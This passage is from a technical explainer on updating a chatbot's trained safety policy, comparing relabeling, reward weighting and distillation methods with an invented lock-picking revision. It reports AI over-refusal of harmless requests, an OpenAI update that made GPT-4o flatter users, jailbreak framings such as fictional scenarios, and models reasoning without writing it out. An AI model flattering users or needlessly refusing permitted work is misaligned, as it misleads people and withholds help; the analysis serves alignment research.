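The invert loss is standard direct preference optimization with the label swapped, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive it is to changes in likelihood. The punish loss falls as both responses become less likely, and its gradient shrinks once they are unlikely. The retain loss penalizes any drift from the old model on pairs whose labels are still correct.

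Punishing a response teaches the model what to avoid but not what to write instead. TRACE therefore has an optional step in which a language model writes a compliant response, and the chatbot is trained to prefer it to the previously chosen one. This step could supply the partial answers that the old lock data lacks, but it requires generating new data. *The Realignment Problem* warns that such corrections may introduce artifacts. In one of the paper's sample answers, about a database attack called SQL injection, the retrained model labels its paragraphs "R1" to "R4", the numbers of requirements in the new policy. It probably learned this from corrections written by a language model that had been given the policy.

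TRACE also gives some pairs more influence than others, using an alignment impact score. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a loss changes with each of the model's parameters. TRACE computes one gradient, $g_J$, for a small batch of pairs that represents the new policy as a whole, and another, $g_i$, for each pair it wants to invert or punish. The score is their dot product:

$$w_i = \langle g_J, g_i\rangle$$

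A high score means training on this pair moves the model in the same direction as training on the whole batch. The exact formula for a pair's contribution also includes the inverse of a large matrix describing the curvature of the loss. TRACE replaces that matrix with a single constant, which makes the score practical to compute but only approximate.

For example, if a model has two parameters and an overall gradient of $(3, 1)$, a pair with gradient $(2, 1)$ scores $3\times2 + 1\times1 = 7$, a pair with gradient $(1, 0)$ scores 3, and a pair with gradient $(-1, 2)$ scores −1. The conference version, described step by step in *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), changes negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, so the three pairs would have weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

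The representative batch comes from the judge's sorting, without human labels. About a third of it is retained pairs and another third is inverted pairs. The rest matches a punished response with a random compliant one from the dataset, which may answer a different question. If the judge consistently misreads the policy, its mistakes affect the overall gradient too, and the pairs it got wrong may get more weight.

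The full objective adds up the three parts:

$$L = \sum_{i\in I} w_i L_{\text{invert},i} + \sum_{j\in P} w_j L_{\text{punish},j} + \alpha\sum_{k\in R} L_{\text{retain},k}$$

$I$, $P$ and $R$ are the invert, punish and retain groups, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull toward old behavior. The first version applied weights only to the punished pairs and allowed negative weights. A negative weight would reverse the punish loss and make a forbidden response more likely, so the conference version corrects a flaw in the formula. But the human ratings, benchmark scores and attack rates are the same in both versions, so the correction may concern the write-up more than the experiments.

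### What the tests of TRACE found

The experiments retrained the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. One test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety comparisons covering 19 kinds of harm. The new policy ranked these harms in four tiers, allowed some content in educational, historical, therapeutic or journalistic settings, and added requirements such as acknowledging uncertainty. When asked for help with severe anxiety, the old model only referred the user to a professional, while the retrained model also suggested breathing exercises and talking to friends.

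The other test, SynthValueBench, used 30,000 prompts from the same source with responses written by GPT-4o. Its old policy had four rules. The revision kept the rules on financial crime and intellectual property unchanged. It replaced a ban on personal attacks with a requirement to give sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asks for critique, and it extended the ban on medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine.

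The table compares TRACE with a model fully retrained on relabeled pairs and with U2A, an earlier method that only suppresses unwanted responses.

| Measure | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People preferred it to U2A, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.1% | 81.8% | – |
| People preferred it to U2A, SynthValueBench | 92.4% | 85.3% | – |
| Responses that comply with the new policy | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
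| The same, with 10% of the judge's labels flipped | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| The same, with 20% flipped | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| Successful attacks using a fictional scenario | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks forbidding the model to refuse | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

TRACE follows the new policy clearly better than plain suppression but not as well as full retraining, which people preferred to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on SynthValueBench, according to the first version. The 81.8% is a win rate over U2A, although the project's website describes it as the share of the gap to full retraining that TRACE closes. TRACE's new behavior is also easier to break, since framing a harmful request as fiction worked more than twice as often against TRACE as against the fully retrained model. On tests of general ability, TRACE lost little except on HellaSwag,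 a test of everyday reasoning, where its score fell from 81.4 to 78.2 after the PKU-SafeRLHF update.

Removing the sorting from the method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 70.7% to 58.1%, and removing the impact weights instead lowered it to 62.8%. Removing the retain loss raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1.

The compliance figures need some caution because GPT-4o sorted the pairs, supplied the labels for full retraining and then graded the finished models, as the repository of Sen Sharma and colleagues shows. A response counts as compliant if it fits GPT-4o's reading of the policy, which may differ from the policy writers' reading. Full retraining scores 100% on SynthValueBench in the paper's first version, apparently by definition, but 73.8% in the conference version's noise test. The human ratings are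 a more independent check, but the first version describes them inconsistently. In that version, TRACE moves a model from the new policy back to the old one, yet raters are asked which response best follows the new one.

### Relabeling a human dataset with selected rules

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI judge's labels are better or worse than people's, which TRACE does not do. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, and 100 safety rules written by GPT-4. For each pair of responses, a small trained model picked the five rules on which the two probably differed most, favoring rules relevant to the prompt. Llama3-70B then rated both responses against those five rules, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one.

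The team trained reward models on the relabeled pairs and on the same pairs with their human labels, then checked which response each model scored higher on a safety benchmark. With 5,000 pairs, averaged over two runs, the results were:

| Benchmark prompts | Number | Human labels | Rule-based labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions a model should not answer | 136 | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
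| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Other requests to refuse | 154 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 250 | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| All | 740 | 91.2% | 93.7% |

Relabeling improved the total by 2.5 points but made the reward model more likely to favor refusing a harmless request. This tendency also increased with 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. About two-thirds of the benchmark consists of prompts that call for a refusal, so favoring refusals raises the total. If prompts to refuse and prompts to answer counted equally, the improvement would be about 0.8 points.

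A developer trying to reduce needless refusals should be wary of this result, since automatic relabeling could increase them. The experiment used general rules, such as avoiding judgmental language, rather than a revised policy. To use a new rule, a developer would have to add it to the pool and retrain the small model that selects rules, because that model has learned to choose only among the original 100.

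### Generating new responses instead

In 2022, Constitutional AI applied its AI judge to new responses instead of stored ones. The model wrote pairs of answers to prompts meant to draw out harmful behavior, and the judge compared each pair using a randomly chosen written principle. After changing the principles, a developer can repeat the process, so the new data need not contain any old answers or old harm labels.

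For the lock revision, regenerating responses works better than re-scoring because the old pairs contain no partial answers. The developer can keep the old prompts about named padlocks, ask a model to write several partial answers that vary in detail, and have the judge compare them with refusals and full instructions.

Regeneration throws away human judgments that are still correct. It also takes more computing than reading stored responses, and the new labels still depend on the judge. A sensible combination is to keep pairs the revised policy doesn't affect, re-score pairs whose preference it reverses, and generate new responses where the old data lacks the wanted answer.

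### When re-scoring adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a revision reverses the correct label for a share $s$ of $N$ preference pairs, and the judge gives the wrong label at rate $e$. Then

$$\text{wrong labels if left alone} = sN \qquad\qquad \text{wrong labels after re-scoring} = eN$$

Re-scoring everything reduces the number of wrong labels only if the judge's error rate $e$ is lower than the share of stale labels $s$. With 100,000 pairs, $s$ at 5% and $e$ at 10%, re-scoring raises the number of wrong labels from 5,000 to 10,000, because the judge corrects 4,500 stale labels but spoils 9,500 that were right. In the earlier invented lock dataset, where only 0.2% of labels were stale, even a judge that is right 99% of the time would raise the number of wrong labels from 200 to 1,000.

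The developer can avoid most of this damage by re-scoring only pairs that the revision touches. Suppose a filter flags a share $t$ of all pairs and catches a share $\rho$ of the reversed ones. The number of wrong labels is then

$$(1-\rho)sN + etN$$

where the first part counts stale labels that the filter missed and the second counts the judge's errors on flagged pairs. If the filter flags 8% of the pairs and catches 90% of the reversed ones, the example changes as follows:

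| What the developer does | Wrong labels in 100,000 |
|---|---:|
| Leave all labels alone | 5,000 |
| Re-score all pairs, 10% judge error | 10,000 |
| Re-score flagged pairs, 10% judge error | 1,300 |
| Re-score flagged pairs, 25% judge error | 2,500 |

Re-scoring the flagged pairs helps whenever $e < \rho s/t$. The right-hand side is the share of flagged pairs whose labels are stale, about 56% here, so even a mediocre judge can be useful if the filter is good.

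The filter that selects pairs for re-scoring has to reflect the new policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) saved work on a collection of 40 million pairs by keeping labels that its current reward model agreed with and sending the disputed ones to AI judges. That worked for cleaning up noisy data, but a reward model trained on the old labels will tend to agree with them, so it would miss many of the pairs that need changing. A search for the topic, or a judge that reads the revised text, is a better filter. TRACE has its judge sort every pair, so the judge's mistakes can also affect labels that didn't need changing. If the judge is wrong about 5% of responses, independently, and 5% of pairs belong in the invert and punish groups, it missorts about 5.2% of the dataset.

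These calculations assume that every old label was correct under the old policy, but people make mistakes. If labelers had chosen wrongly in a random 10% of cases, about 14% of the labels would be wrong after the revision, and re-scoring everything with a judge that has a 10% error rate would help. The calculations also assume that one response in each pair is right, which fails when both are unacceptable refusals. Finally, they assume that the judge is equally reliable everywhere, but its reliability varies and may well be lowest near the new boundary. In *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) criticize methods that correct noisy preferences uniformly, because the errors differ from case to case.

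The pattern of wrong labels matters as well as their number, because scattered random errors do less harm than stale labels that all favor refusing. A developer might therefore accept more errors overall to correct the behavior that prompted the revision. But a judge biased toward refusals will leave many of those stale labels in place. The test of TRACE with flipped labels used artificial errors, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a consistently biased judge.

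### Whether several judges would fix the errors

Suppose three judges each err on 10% of pairs and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistake on 5% of the pairs and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more judges that share those mistakes could never bring the rate below 5%.

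Some evidence suggests that real model judges have biases that voting would not remove. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight leading models to choose between two chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The models' preferences differed systematically from people's. Even the steadiest models reversed about a quarter of their choices when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. The models also agreed little with one another, so many of their errors were not shared, and a vote would cancel some of them. A small model trained on the human judgments did better than any of the eight judges, which had no such training.

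Liu and colleagues tested pooling more directly by combining repeated verdicts from several strong models to select preference pairs. This raised their reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people selected the pairs. Showing the judges similar examples that people had labeled gained 0.9 points over judging without them. The experiment covered just one round of selection and no policy change, and weak judges could explain the result just as easily as shared biases. Still, it suggests paying for a modest set of careful human labels before adding more judges.

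How people label the pairs also matters. In a separate comparison, annotators' labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each pair and tools such as search engines. A developer that gives reviewers old pairs without explaining the new rule may gain little from their work.

### Which pairs people should review

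Reviewers should first check the pairs whose labels the judge would reverse, because a mistake there replaces a correct human label with a wrong one. In the example with a filter, the judge would reverse about 4,400 labels, and reviewers could check a sample from each kind of request. They should then check pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses swap places or on which the judges disagree. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) use a related signal, sending people the answers on which the reward model and the chatbot conflict most.

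Reviewers also need to check some pairs on which all the judges agreed, because disagreement will not reveal a bias that they all share. If the revision is meant to reduce refusals, reviewers might start with pairs in which every judge still prefers the refusal.

Finding stale labels that the filter missed is harder. In the example, 500 of them remain among 92,000 unflagged pairs. A random sample of 300 pairs would contain none of them about a fifth of the time, so reviewers would do better to search for related topics and unusual wording, such as questions about "opening" a padlock that never mention picking it. When both responses in a pair are wrong, it is more useful for reviewers to write an acceptable answer or correct one of the responses than to choose between them.

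## Old reward models combined with new rules

A developer can also keep the reward model it trained on old preference pairs and add a rule-based reward for the revised behavior. Adding rules to a reward model tends to work well when both reflect the same preferences. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) used a language model to extract rules from preference data, then added the share of those rules that a response satisfied to a reward model's score. A small model trained this way had a 28.6% higher win rate on a chat benchmark than one trained with the reward model alone.

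After a revision, the two scores can conflict. On questions about locks, the legacy reward model still favors refusals, while the grader favors partial answers. In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues call this kind of conflict the key problem when the goals of training change. When a developer adds the two scores, the weight on the rules determines how far the new preferences override the old ones.

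### How much weight the new rule needs

Suppose a user asks how to pick a named padlock. The legacy reward model gives a refusal 2.0 points and a partial answer 0.5. For meeting the new rule, the grader gives the refusal 0.1 and the partial answer 0.9. If the rule has weight $w$, the totals are $2.0 + 0.1w$ and $0.5 + 0.9w$. The partial answer comes out ahead when $0.8w > 1.5$, so the weight must exceed 1.875. To get the one-point lead that the hinge loss asks for, the developer needs $0.8w \geq 2.5$, or a weight of at least 3.125. In general,

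$$w \geq \frac{\Delta r + m}{\Delta \phi}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the refusal's lead in the legacy score, $\Delta\phi$ is the partial answer's lead in the grader's score, and $m$ is the margin the developer wants. A less certain grader makes the required weight larger. If it gave the two responses 0.3 and 0.7, the weight for a one-point lead would double to 6.25.

The size of the margin matters because a model that has learned to refuse rarely gives partial answers. In the earlier loophole example, a one-point lead raised a response from 1% of tries to about 60%. If partial answers also start at 1%, a weight of 2 puts them ahead by only 0.1 points and raises their share to about 1.6%.

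A very large weight on the grader's score causes a different problem, because it can override the legacy reward model where that model is still right. The legacy model learned to score full instructions below refusals, and the developer still wants that order. Suppose a response gives full instructions for "padlocks of this type". The legacy model gives it −1, but the grader misses the loophole and gives it 1.0.

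| Weight on the rule | Refusal | Partial answer | Loophole response |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1.875 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0.88 |
| 3.125 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 18.50 | 19.00 |

Because of the old score, the partial answer outscores the loophole response at any weight below 15. But it leads both the loophole response and the refusal by at least a point only at weights between 3.125 and 5. The same weight also has to work for many prompts. If the old reward model put the refusal four points ahead on another question, the partial answer would need a weight of 6.25 to lead by one point, which is above that range.

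### What happened with hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tested weights set by hand instead of fitted. They gave an ideal response 1 point, one with minor style flaws 1/3, an unwanted or illogical one −1/3, and one with forbidden content −1. A second run multiplied these values by ten. Both runs used the reward model trained only on helpfulness, so they show the effect of the weights without the influence of a legacy model.

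| Weights | No unsafe content | Allowed requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set, small | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

With the small weights, the chatbot stayed safe but learned almost nothing about style. An ideal refusal scored two points more than forbidden content but only two-thirds of a point more than a slightly flawed refusal, and the reward model's own scores could easily outweigh that difference. So a weight that is too small may still be enough to enforce the most serious rules but not the finer ones.

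With the larger weights, the chatbot learned the style but refused 12.3% of allowed requests, about twice as many as with fitted weights. Mu and colleagues don't explain why. Large weights magnify the grader's mistakes and outweigh the reward model's preference for helpful answers, and either effect could be responsible. But refusals rose only 2.6 points from the small weights to the large ones, and that increase could be due to chance. The fitted weights also differ in more than size, since they vary by response type and cover individual propositions as well as the five classes.

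A new reward can also weaken an old one that was preventing unwanted behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

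### Adding rules to a run with outdated safety data

Mu and colleagues also tested the conflict directly. They trained one chatbot with outdated safety data and another with the same data plus the rule-based reward, then repeated the comparison with current human safety data and with helpfulness data alone. These chatbots were much smaller than the ones in the main experiment. The team tested them on about 1,300 prompts and averaged the results over five checkpoints near the end of training.

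| Reward model's training data | Rules added | No unsafe content | Allowed requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style | F1 score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | No | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0.0% | 87.7 |
| Helpfulness and outdated safety data | Yes | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% | 94.2 |
| Helpfulness and current safety data | No | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
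| Helpfulness and current safety data | Yes | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9 |
| Helpfulness only | No | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness only | Yes | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |

Adding the rules to the reward model trained on outdated data cut needless refusals from 19.9% to 9.2% of allowed requests. Safety rose by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The chatbot went from never refusing in the ideal style to doing so 75.2% of the time.

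These figures depend on how the paper's table of raw results is interpreted. Its safety and over-refusal headings match the paper's text for the two outdated-data chatbots but seem to be swapped for the others, so the figures above follow the text. If the headings were swapped for the outdated-data chatbots too, the rules would have raised safety by about 10 points and barely changed over-refusal, which would contradict the text's description of the outdated-data chatbot as refusing too much. The F1 scores are the same either way, because swapping the two measures doesn't change the result of the formula.

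The F1 scores are also the best evidence that an old reward model need not prevent an update. The three chatbots trained without rules scored between 85.7 and 89.9, while those trained with rules all scored about 94. With the rules added, the chatbot trained with the outdated reward model still refused slightly more allowed requests than the one trained with the helpfulness-only reward model (9.2% against 6.3%), but this difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

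When the labels were already current, adding rules cut needless refusals by 16 points but also lowered safety by about 3 points and ideal refusal style by about 10. A developer whose reward model already gets a behavior right may get better results by leaving out rules about that behavior.

It is hard to tell how much of the problem with the outdated data came from its age. Mu and colleagues do not say how the old rules differed from the new ones or how many labels the change reversed. The chatbot trained on current safety data refused 24.7% of allowed requests, even more than the one trained on outdated data, so over-refusal is not a reliable sign of stale labels. Refusal style is a better sign, since only the chatbot trained on current data learned the ideal style. But the helpfulness-only chatbot never used that style either, so the old data may have taught a different style or none at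 all.

The two outdated-data chatbots also learned from outdated demonstrations, so comparing them shows what the rules added, but not how much of the original problem came from the reward model rather than from habits the chatbot had already learned. The automatic evaluation used the same propositions as the rule-based reward, which probably favored the chatbots trained with rules. None of the tests involved a new type of response like the partial answer, so the lock revision could be harder than the results suggest.

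### When the training algorithm rescales rewards

The weight calculation assumes that training uses the total reward unchanged. Many developers now use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average total reward from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this discards information. In a group of two, the better response always gets about 0.71 and the worse one about −0.71, however large the gap between their total rewards.

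This makes a weight close to 1.875 especially risky in the lock example. The refusal and the partial answer nearly tie, so a tiny change in the grader's score determines which one ranks higher, and the rescaling turns that small lead into a full-strength training signal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that opposed rewards can cancel out in the total, which shrinks the standard deviation and amplifies noise.

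Liu and colleagues' method rescales each reward separately before adding them. With one refusal and one partial answer, the legacy scores become 0.71 for the refusal and −0.71 for the partial answer, and the grader's scores become −0.71 and 0.71. The partial answer then wins at any rule weight above 1, rather than only above 1.875. A developer that changes its training algorithm therefore has to choose the weight again, even if the rules and the reward model stay the same.

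Rescaling each reward separately does not turn a rule into a firm ban. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, notes that a conversation that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule could still beat a safe one that scores 5.

Changing a weight may also have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems correctly within a length limit. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. Refusing a question about a padlock is likewise easier than writing a good partial answer. A weight that ranks finished responses correctly may therefore be too small to change what the model learns to write.

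Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With this method, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but so did the share of overlong answers, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight then had a more predictable effect.

### Four ways to resolve the conflict

The easiest remedy is to refit the weights, which can offset a steady bias toward refusals. Refitting works less well if the bias varies widely from prompt to prompt, as in the example where one question needed a weight of 6.25. If the old behavior still scores higher than the new one after refitting, the developer needs another remedy.

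A developer could ignore the old reward model's score on the affected prompts. Mu and colleagues tested a version of this by using only the rule-based reward on safety-related prompts and keeping the reward model for all others. Compared with using both scores, safety was about the same (94.1% against 94.5%), but the chatbot refused 8.7% of allowed requests instead of 6.3%. The dropped score came from a helpfulness model, which probably encouraged answering. Dropping an old model that encourages refusing could instead reduce refusals, so the test is better evidence of the losses from this approach than of the gains. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) similarly uses rules where it can verify an answer and a reward model for open-ended questions.

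Ignoring the old score also discards what the reward model learned about clear writing and accurate facts. The conditional reward that Liu and colleagues used would keep some of that information. In the lock example, it would count the legacy score only for responses that meet the new rule. The refusal would get $0.1w$ and the partial answer $0.5 + 0.9w$, so the partial answer would win at any positive weight. But reward model scores can be negative. If the legacy model gave the partial answer −2, meeting the rule would add −2 to its total and nothing to the refusal's, so the developer would first have to shift the legacy scores above zero.

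Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that simply blending a reward model's scores with pass-or-fail checks tended to destabilize training. Their method instead groups responses by whether they pass and rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow range within each group. For example, failing responses might score between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing ones between 0.9 and 1.1. On math problems with answers that are hard to check, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 using the checks alone and 54.6 using the reward model alone.

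With this method, a refusal that failed the new lock rule could never outscore a partial answer that passed, however much the legacy model preferred it. The legacy model would still rank the partial answers, though, and might favor those most like refusals. If the grader wrongly failed a good partial answer, a high score from the legacy model could not lift it above the answers that passed. One of the math checkers that Tao and colleagues examined almost never accepted a wrong answer but recognized only about 10% of the right ones.

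The other two remedies change the reward model itself. Retraining it on corrected labels and new pairs with partial answers removes the cause of the conflict, but requires much of the data work that the developer hoped to avoid. Once the developer has found the stale pairs, removing them and retraining on the rest takes less work, because nobody has to write or label anything new. However, the reward model must then generalize from its other data to score lock questions, and it may still favor refusals.

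Even an imperfect cleanup lowers the weight the rule needs. If removing the stale pairs cut the refusal's lead from 1.5 points to 0.3, the weight needed for a one-point margin would fall from 3.125 to 1.625, and the grader's mistakes would do less damage. The helpfulness-only reward model in Mu and colleagues' experiments is an extreme case, because its training data contained no safety pairs. With rules added, it led to an F1 score of 94.1, compared with 94.2 for the outdated reward model. The two chatbots learned from different demonstrations, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives a developer little reason to clean its old data before trying new weights.

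## Training revised rules into a model

With suitable weights, the reward is higher for a partial answer about a padlock than for a refusal. But the chatbot doesn't use the grader or the reward model when it answers a user, so it will keep refusing until further training changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

For Premise 4 to hold, the chatbot has to drop a habit of refusing during that training, even though earlier training reinforced the habit many times. It also has to apply the new rule to questions outside the training set, such as one about a bicycle lock or one in another language. It has to keep refusing to help burglars and stay as good at arithmetic as it was before.

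### Learning from a copy that reads the policy

A model can also be trained to follow a written policy without a reward, through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own ability to follow a policy in its prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the policy along with each request, while a second copy, the student, sees only the request and is trained to respond as the teacher would.

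The method begins with a strong language model that reads the policy and writes requests that violate it, varying the category, severity and wording. This takes no human labels, but some of the requests are useless because the student already handles them well. To find the useful ones, the teacher writes a response $y_T$ to each request $x$, the student writes a response $y_S$, and the method computes

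$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the student assigns to a response without seeing the policy. If the student's own answer averages −0.4 and the teacher's averages −1.9, the score is 1.5, which means the student assigns its own answer about 4.5 times as much probability per token. If the averages are −0.5 and −0.7, the policy hardly changes the answer and the score is only 0.2. The method keeps the requests with the highest scores. A high score shows that the two answers differ, but the teacher's could still be wrong, so a developer would still want to read some of the selected answers.

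The student then answers the selected requests, and training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x, C)\big)\right]$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, the teacher is $\pi_T$, and $C$ is the policy text. The student generates the response $\hat{y}$, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. The formula compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities at every position and adds up the differences.

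The order of the two models inside $D_{KL}$ matters. A word adds about 0.46 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, but its own contribution is close to zero if the two probabilities are swapped. Training therefore concentrates on removing things the teacher would almost never write, which suits a new prohibition.

Comparing tokens also helps with a model that rarely produces the wanted answer. Suppose a chatbot gives partial answers to padlock questions in 2% of its attempts. About 85% of the time, a group of eight attempts would contain no partial answer for reinforcement learning to reward. With distillation, the student can learn even from an attempt that opens with "I'm sorry", because the teacher gives a higher probability to a different opening. Wu and colleagues compare only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely, so this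 works only if the better opening is among them.

### How well the trained model kept to the policy

For their main test, Wu and colleagues adapted a US government guide to the risks of generative AI into a set of instructions. They compared their method with several others, including demonstrations written to fit the policy and reinforcement learning with a reward model that reads it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were:

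| Version | Average unsafe rate | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) | Math test (MATH500) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Original model with the policy in its prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Trained on demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6% | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 50.7 | 52.4 |
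| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 51.3 | 54.2 |

The unsafe rate is the average of four tests. The original model already refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests in two of them, so almost all the improvement came from the two tests with disguised requests. The unsafe rate fell from 62.3% to 12.4% on one of these and from 61.0% to 15.4% on the other.

PolicyAlign was barely safer than reinforcement learning, but it refused fewer harmless questions. It still refused more of them than the original model did, which is unsurprising because the student was trained only on requests for things the policy forbids.

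The student also ended up much safer than the original model was when given the policy, even though that model was its first teacher. Wu and colleagues don't explain this, but two of their training settings may account for it. The loss favors the teacher's most confident behavior, so a teacher that usually declines can produce a student that nearly always does. The teacher also improves during training, because its parameters move 1% of the way toward the student's after each step. After the 50 steps in this experiment, about 60% of the teacher still came from the original model.

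Training on selected requests instead of the same number of randomly chosen ones raised the share of disguised requests the model resisted from 74.1% to 87.6% in one test and from 72.0% to 84.2% in the other. The share of harmless questions it answered stayed about the same. Training a model of this size took about 10 hours on a single data-center processor. All the tests used single text messages, not long conversations.

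### Loosening or reversing a rule

Every policy in these experiments required a general-purpose chatbot to be more careful. A financial policy, for example, lowered the average harmfulness of responses to improper requests from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the model still answered 99.3% of proper ones. None of the models had first learned a contrary rule, and Wu and colleagues leave new versions of a policy to future work.

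The method would need changes to handle the lock revision. A general question about locks doesn't violate the revised policy, so a generator prompted to write violations would never produce one. The developer would have to prompt it for requests that the old and new policies treat differently. The selection score could then work well, because the student's default answer follows the old rule and the teacher's follows the new one.

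But if earlier training made the model refuse every lock question, the teacher may keep refusing even when the policy in its prompt allows an explanation. Both copies would then give nearly the same answer, so the score would be close to zero and the filter would discard the questions whose answers need correcting. A developer should therefore read the teacher's answers before training and, if they are refusals, add worked examples to its prompt or use a different model as the teacher.

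OpenAI's switch to safe completions loosened a rule by changing some requests about wrongdoing from forbidden to "allowed (with restrictions)". But Yuan and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their result shows that a model can learn the looser rule, but not that a model already trained to refuse can unlearn that behavior.

One experiment with TRACE, the relabeling method, comes closer to testing a reversed rule, because its two policies had opposite rules about harsh criticism. But the human ratings cover the whole revision, so they don't separately measure how well the model learned the reversed rule.

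Repeatedly reversing a model's training may reduce the model's general ability and make each further change harder. Both happened when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, alternately removed and restored the safety training of open models.

### Models that recall the policy from memory

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out their thinking before they answer. The method teaches a model to consult the policy as it thinks, without the policy's text in its prompt.

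To make the training examples, the developer adds the policy for the relevant category to a request and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt but keeps the reasoning that refers to it. A model trained on these examples learns to produce the relevant rules when they are not in the prompt, and reinforcement learning refines its answers.

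Yuan and colleagues give an example of the effect. When o3 received the more suspicious version of the firework question, it refused, and its reasoning cited a rule against instructions that help people make or use weapons, although the user's message contained no such rule.

Rewriting the policy document doesn't change the rules a model has already learned. After the lock revision, a model trained this way would still recall that lock-picking help is forbidden, and its reasoning would be sound but based on an outdated rule. The developer has to generate new examples with the revised text and remove old ones that cite the earlier version, or the model may learn both versions.

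The written reasoning helps with checking because a developer can see whether the model cites the old rule or the new one. This check may become less dependable as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

Having a model memorize a long list of rules may also work poorly. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the demonstration stage of deliberative alignment on two small open models, using 500 examples. The reasoning in the examples cited detailed rules in one version, and in the other drew on a few simple principles and sample cases, which served as precedents.

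Training on cases worked better than training on detailed rules for both models, but the advantage was larger for Llama-3-8B. Before training, an automated attack that rewords harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3-8B 44.4% of the time. The rate fell to 38.0% after training on detailed rules and 30.5% after training on cases. For Deepthought-8B, it fell from 84.0% to 79.9% with rules and 78.6% with cases. Training Deepthought-8B on plain refusals cut the rate to 51.4% but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

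The versions differed in both the length of the rules and whether they included cases, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It still suggests that a developer training a model on the lock revision should include worked cases as well as the new sentence. These could include a general question, a question that names a padlock, and one from someone who has announced a burglary.

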